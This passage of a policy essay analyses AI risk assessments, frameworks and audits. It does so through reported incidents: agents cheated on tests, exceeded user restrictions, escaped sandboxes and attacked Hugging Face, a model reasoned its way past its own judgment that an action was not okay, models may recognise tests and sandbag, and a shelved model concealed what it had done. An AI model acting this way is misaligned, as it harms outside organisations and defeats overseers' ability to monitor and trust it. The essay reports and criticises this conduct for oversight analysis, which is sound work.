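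It would still have been hard to predict an attack of this size, and readers at the time drew different conclusions from the same evidence. METR called the cheating "a reassuring sign", because OpenAI had detected and reported it and so would probably detect something worse. METR relied partly on OpenAI's extensive monitoring of the models its own staff used, but that monitoring did not extend to the July tests. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi was more worried about the model's willingness to "blow past user restrictions". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, later wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

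OpenAI's wording may also have reassured readers. Its summary of METR's evaluation put "cheating" in quotation marks and suggested that the behaviour might reflect "improved instruction following" and training for persistence. OpenAI later found that the July agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, which supports the explanation about persistence. But "improved instruction following" is too flattering a description, because the model was breaking the rules of the test.

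OpenAI added that the rates of misaligned behaviour remained low in absolute terms. A low rate is less comforting when a developer runs many agents at once, and METR reports that the July tests involved tens of thousands. At a hypothetical rate of one in a thousand, about 20 of 20,000 agents would look for a way out. Once the agents could exchange messages, hundreds of them could use what one had discovered.

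Assessments may be better at finding what a model can do than at predicting what it will do. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a useful warning when it reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model not yet released, might reach the company's highest level of hacking ability.

### What brought each hazard to light

| Hazard | What first revealed it | Delay |
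|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on tests and exceeds its instructions | Assessments by OpenAI, METR and the UK institute | None, as they reported it before general release |
| Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | OpenAI staff, in late May | About two weeks |
| Agents move through OpenAI's network | An alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June | One day after they gained control of shared software |
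| Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in on 16 July | Five days |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | A review that OpenAI's disclosure prompted | About three months or more for the earliest |

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the attack to its model on 20 July, a day after an alert about later activity on its own network. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

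OpenAI's staff and software had picked up signs of trouble well before July. On 27 June the staff on call traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board and decided the test could continue. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders handling the response did not know what colleagues had seen in May. They closed the routes they had found and let the tests resume. The company already had the information that a risk assessment is supposed to produce, but it didn't reach the people who could have stopped the work.

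OpenAI's training records for the research model also contained a warning. When the company later reviewed one training run, it found that the agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and weaknesses, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The Nimrod engineers had likewise failed to look for trends in their fuel leak data. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitoring software using what it learned from the attack.

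Anthropic's review shows how much depends on knowing what to look for. Suppose that an assessor had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random. The chance that the sample included at least one of the six bad ones is:

1 − (1 − 1,000 / 141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04

To have an even chance of finding one, the assessor would have had to read about 15,400 runs. But Anthropic's staff searched specifically for signs of internet access, found the first suspicious runs on the day they started, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The same search would have been possible in May, but Anthropic ran it only after another company's accident suggested it.

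### Models that recognise tests

Even when an assessor knows what to look for, the model may recognise that it is being assessed. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic writes in its 2026 risk report that it thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect. A model that spots a test might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately perform badly, for example to improve its chances of release or to get lighter monitoring.

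An example with invented figures shows how much this could hide. A model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks. In 1,000 tests that it took for real work, an assessor would expect about ten cases and would almost certainly see at least one. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the expected number falls to one, and the chance of seeing none is:

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

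A careful assessor would report a clean result for a dangerous model more than a third of the time. That result would be weak evidence, and no one could tell this from the test data.

Measures of whether models recognise tests are hard to interpret. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out, the lower figure may not be good news. The model might notice fewer tests, or it might notice them without saying so. Apollo also found that in about 70 per cent of samples from one assessment, the model completely misjudged what the test was measuring.

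In the 2026 incidents, models did harm because they guessed wrongly about the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that one of its actions would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Most of OpenAI's agents already had the correct answers to their problems, but they kept attacking for days because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them.

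Anthropic plans to make its tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of real work inside the company. This would make it harder for a model to behave well just because it is being tested. But more realistic tests also make it harder for a model to notice when it has left the test and reached a real company. The most recent of the three Claude models did stop once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic thinks this may be a sign of improvement but cautions that it wasn't a controlled comparison.

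Anthropic also wants evidence that doesn't depend on tests seeming real, such as results from monitoring models after release. Monitoring helps only where the developer does it, and neither company was monitoring the tests that went wrong closely enough to stop them.

### How much an assessment could have found

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science is too young for anyone to verify developers' claims about keeping control of AI. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine its human overseers. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. The companies' safety claims are also "far too high-level and imprecise" for an auditor to confirm or disprove.

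She wants companies and outside investigators to first produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy the precautions that work, independent scientists could join the argument, and readers could judge whether the investigators did a good job.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates her point. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't regard any of these figures as robust. A threshold that depended on this estimate would be almost impossible to audit.

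Cotra works for METR, which carries out the kind of investigation she recommends, though she was writing in a personal capacity. She acknowledges limits to her proposal, since her team did not publish the instructions it gave to the AI systems that analysed the Hugging Face records, and developers will always want to withhold some commercial secrets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months.

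Her argument explains some of what the documents missed in 2026. Nobody had a reliable way to forecast that 700 agents would organise an attack together. The agents also used software flaws that OpenAI didn't know about and that a competent test of the sandbox might not have found.

An assessor could have examined the controls without a mature science of AI, for example by finding out whether Anthropic's test machines had an internet connection or whether OpenAI's monitoring covered its most dangerous tests. OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, so the company had evidence that its isolation could fail. Developers could have made precise claims about these controls, and outsiders could have checked them.

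OpenAI now makes one such claim by requiring its monitoring software to run on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. An auditor could check the company's logs against that rule. By 19 August, OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

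According to Business Standard, OpenAI described in October tests of its monitoring against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable it. On 13 November Anthropic published a paper recommending restricted environments and real-time monitoring for hacking tests. OpenAI's tests come closest to the control test that was missing in July. They can measure how well the monitoring detects behaviour like that of the July agents, but they give less assurance about behaviour that nobody has yet recorded or thought to simulate.

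## Whether AI risk documents change what developers do

A developer can describe a danger accurately in a system card and still release the model as planned. To tell whether an assessment mattered, a reader needs to know what the company would have done without it.

Suppose the baker's assessment recommends non-slip treads for the steps to the flour store. If she ordered the treads the week after she wrote it, the assessment probably led her to buy them. If the receipt is dated a month before the assessment, she was recording a decision she had already made, which might help the next owner but made nobody safer at the time.

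The baker might have planned to buy the treads anyway, so the order of events doesn't prove that the risk assessment led her to buy them. A written trigger is better evidence. It is a rule, set before anyone knows the result, that ties a finding to an action, such as "if anyone slips, nobody carries sacks down the steps until we have fitted treads". With that rule in place, the baker would find it harder to dismiss a slip as too minor to count.

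Safety frameworks contain triggers of this kind. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, once a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually adds precautions, tests how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That last step leaves the company a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its promises.

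A good assessment will often confirm the plan, because many plans are sound. Clean results are therefore weak evidence of whether a company acts on its tests. Its response to an unwelcome result is better evidence, especially if acting on that result cost it money.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It based this on internal evaluations and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. The company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra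 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests and decided that Astra did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra that month but restricted its strongest hacking features.

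This looks like a working assessment on both signs. The tests came before the restrictions, and the trigger was much older than the model, since OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also acted in August, while still unsure whether Astra had crossed the threshold.

The restrictions also had drawbacks for users and for OpenAI. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might block legitimate work they mistake for misuse, even work unrelated to security. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. The "Critical" label may also advertise the model's abilities, but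 OpenAI could have had that publicity without adding the monitoring.

It is harder to say how much of this OpenAI would have done if its agents had not attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. An episode from February 2026 offers a comparison. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI classed as High for hacking, one level below Critical. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards for that level, but on page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards against a misbehaving model to apply only if the model could also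 work on its own for long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics thought the wording was perfectly clear.

OpenAI read the same framework narrowly in February and strictly in August, with the Hugging Face attack in between. Part of the difference may be that Critical is a more serious level than High, and two cases are very little evidence. But most likely, the framework and the tests identified Astra as needing restrictions, and the attack made OpenAI less willing to look for ways to avoid them.

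OpenAI's two-week pause in training is harder to attribute. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models that OpenAI meant to deploy. Fortune (2026) linked the pause to the attack, after which OpenAI also isolated its test environments more thoroughly. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI gave both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for its changes and said they were not solely a response to the breach.

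OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the old thresholds. A threshold offers limited protection if the company can rewrite it just as it starts to apply. OpenAI said it was applying tougher safeguards than before, but outsiders can check this only once they can compare the two versions.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than the previous model, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that testers had authorised without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

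The new model was better at persisting with difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on the latter. OpenAI announced this a day before its annual conference for software developers, leaving it with less to sell there.

The test results appear to have changed the decision, but Jain cited an internal standard, and no published threshold seems to have been involved. The framework's threshold for hacking had not prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra with restrictions, and the new model's problems were mainly about honesty and obedience. Jain also didn't say in the quoted remarks how much deception would have been acceptable, so outsiders can't predict whether OpenAI would apply the same standard if a competitor had just released a better model.

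Caution was also easier in September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports the decision alongside an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and OpenAI then paused tool-using work with its most capable models. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved. The UK's AI Security Institute had also found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Earlier in the month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development. These pressures may have made an expensive decision acceptable inside the company, but they can't explain why OpenAI shelved this model for these particular faults.

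The September incident also shows that the August spending had some effect. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. In July, the company did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that companies' test results would not much affect their safeguards or their decisions to train and release models. OpenAI's two decisions about Astra models are evidence against this prediction, but other companies' records give it more support.

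### Rules that gave way

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company would pause if a model reached a certain ability and Anthropic lacked the matching safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

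Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason for changing it. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous ability could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

Written triggers can give assessors a reason to play down what they find. If a single slip on the steps meant closing the bakery for a month, the staff would be tempted to call it a stumble. The more severe the consequence, the more an assessment's author gains from a clean result. Anthropic's critics see the change as a company abandoning a rule once it became inconvenient, which the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024. Its defenders can argue that a pledge the company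 would probably have evaded is worse than none, because it corrupts the tests as well. Later risk reports should help settle this. Karnofsky's argument will look much better if they disclose dangerous abilities sooner and more frankly.

Shortly before SB 53, California's AI transparency law, took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's detailed policy, which remains voluntary, and says it has levels of risk but no binding precautions attached to them. The arrangement has an innocent explanation, because a company can experiment more freely in a voluntary document than in one where it faces a penalty for every broken promise. But it leaves the state with little to enforce, and a document written specifically for the regulator is the closest equivalent in AI to the folder that an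 employer keeps for the inspector.

In Google's case, the question is whether an update was large enough to need a new assessment. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

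The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published any evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that its further evaluations had found no reason to hold the update back. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and the group inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

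That inference may be wrong. Also, the 31.1 per cent score is for Gemini 3 Pro, not the previous version of Deep Think, so the comparison may exaggerate what the update added. But the framework refers to performance, whatever the cause, and an increase of 53 percentage points is material by any ordinary meaning of the word. Google may well have tested the update properly before launch, but it didn't publish the further evaluations, so nobody outside can tell whether the results could have stopped the release.

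xAI had a clearer rule and broke it within a week. Its framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. The company then released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49 per cent. A numerical trigger makes a breach easy for outsiders to see, but it doesn't make anyone inside the company obey it.

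OpenAI, Google and xAI each decided whether their own rule applied. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes don't make clear who has authority to decide.

### What developers did with outsiders' findings

Either side can choose individual cases that support it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, tries to count cases instead. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected evaluations of frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, then looked for public evidence that the companies had acted on the problems the evaluations found.

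| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, on a danger that developers' own frameworks recognise | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

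A company's response counted only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and publicly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14 per cent, received such a response. Casper and colleagues found some effect on government policy for a slightly higher share, 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of these involved binding action.

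The study measures public responses, which may be much rarer than actual ones. Suppose companies fixed 60 per cent of the problems but publicly credited the outside evaluator for only a quarter of the fixes. The study would then find a response in 15 per cent of cases, almost exactly the figure it reported. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since an acknowledgement might help an attacker or a claimant's lawyer. A company may also retire the model before fixing the problem. On the other hand, a company could credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, which would make the evaluator's findings look more influential than they were.

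The figures therefore show how seldom outsiders can check whether developers act on serious warnings, but they can't show that developers ignore 86 per cent of them. An evaluator who never hears what happened can't learn whether her work is useful. The study also concerns only outsiders' findings. A developer's own tests, which it sees before release and trusts more, may affect its decisions more, as in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra.

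Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal arrangements for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. A health and safety inspector who finds an unguarded machine can return to check that it has been guarded, whereas an outside evaluator of AI can usually only publish the finding and hope the developer acts on it.

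### What an outside auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also starts from the problem that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

An auditor, however, can check either the record or the hazard itself. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the company wrongly believed that the machines had no internet access. An auditor who checked only the record would have looked for an approved document saying so, and would have missed the fault. Trying to open a website from one of the machines would have revealed it within a few minutes.

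Industry descriptions of outside assessment lean towards confirming developers' claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) explains that third parties can "confirm evaluations or claims", though it adds that they can also bring independent methods and extra expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes outside evaluations as further evidence for claims about abilities and precautions. An auditor who only confirms claims can examine only the dangers that the developer thought to mention. OpenAI had made no claim about the harm that a routine test could do to another company, so she would have had none to confirm.

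An independent review of a developer's risk report has the same limit if the reviewer sees only the report. As an outsider, she may still notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, or ask how many hazards remain open, which nobody asked about the Nimrod. She would need the underlying test records and access to the model to discover that the evidence itself is wrong. Anthropic has committed to third-party audits, which the Future of Life Institute counts in its favour.

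Illinois, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list among the states that have followed California's approach, is due to require annual audits from 2028. If auditors there judge a developer only against its own framework, they will mostly be checking its paperwork. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to follow. An audit of a precise promise, such as OpenAI's rule that monitoring must run on all tool use by its most capable models, would come much closer to checking the hazard itself.

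A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. Between 6 August and 28 September 2026, OpenAI restricted one model, released it and shelved its successor. An annual auditor could examine whether the company had made those decisions properly, but it would be too late to change them. Developers who expect an audit may be more careful, or they may put their effort into what Power called defendable audit trails.

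Gallagher prefers the model of financial auditing, in which companies don't write the rules that auditors apply to them. In the United States, an independent board writes the accounting standards, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version for AI. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for achieving them. Competition might produce better tests, but it might also let a developer choose the most lenient body, as the managers of Grenfell Tower chose their fire risk assessor. Much would depend on how strictly the government policed the licences.

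Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, considers it a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe fixed standards, because the technology changes so fast. Britain's 1974 Act also avoided detailed rules, but it created a regulator that could enter a workplace and inspect the machines.

### Verification and a duty to prevent harm

Britain's AI Security Institute can examine AI models but can't require developers to submit them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, praises the institute and explains the limits of voluntary cooperation. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about whether the model is safe. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company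 applies its own threshold and judges whether it has met it.

The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of independent verification, and called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a proposed regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, and prohibit a release. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their claims and give evaluators meaningful access. Material changes to a system would trigger a new assessment.

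Verifying claims only checks what a developer has put on record, and a cautious developer could respond by claiming less. The access requirement and the power over training and testing make the proposal much stronger, since a regulator could use them to examine a test environment that no published document mentions. Compulsory reports of near misses would also help. OpenAI's staff first saw agents reach the internet in May, and a regulator that heard about it then could have asked whether the tests should continue. A rule on material changes would also have given a clearer answer about Deep Think, if the regulator, not Google, decided what counted as material.

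The committee also wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Like Britain's general duty on employers, it would address the hazard itself, so a developer could not meet it by following a weak framework that it had written. Someone would still have to decide how much prevention is enough. The committee thinks ministers should decide which risks society accepts, using evidence from the institute, and it admits that none of its approaches is sufficient in isolation. In late November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, also proposed that independent experts assess how effectively companies manage risks, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported. That is a better test for an auditor to apply than whether a company followed its policy.

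Löfstedt's review suggests that a sensible duty to assess risk can still lead to bloated records, as it did among British employers, largely because of pressures from outside that duty. The committee's proposals include clearer liability and routes to redress for people whom AI harms. Those people may well deserve compensation, but developers would then have reason to fear claims, much as British employers do, and developers' lawyers would have a say in how risk reports describe failed tests.
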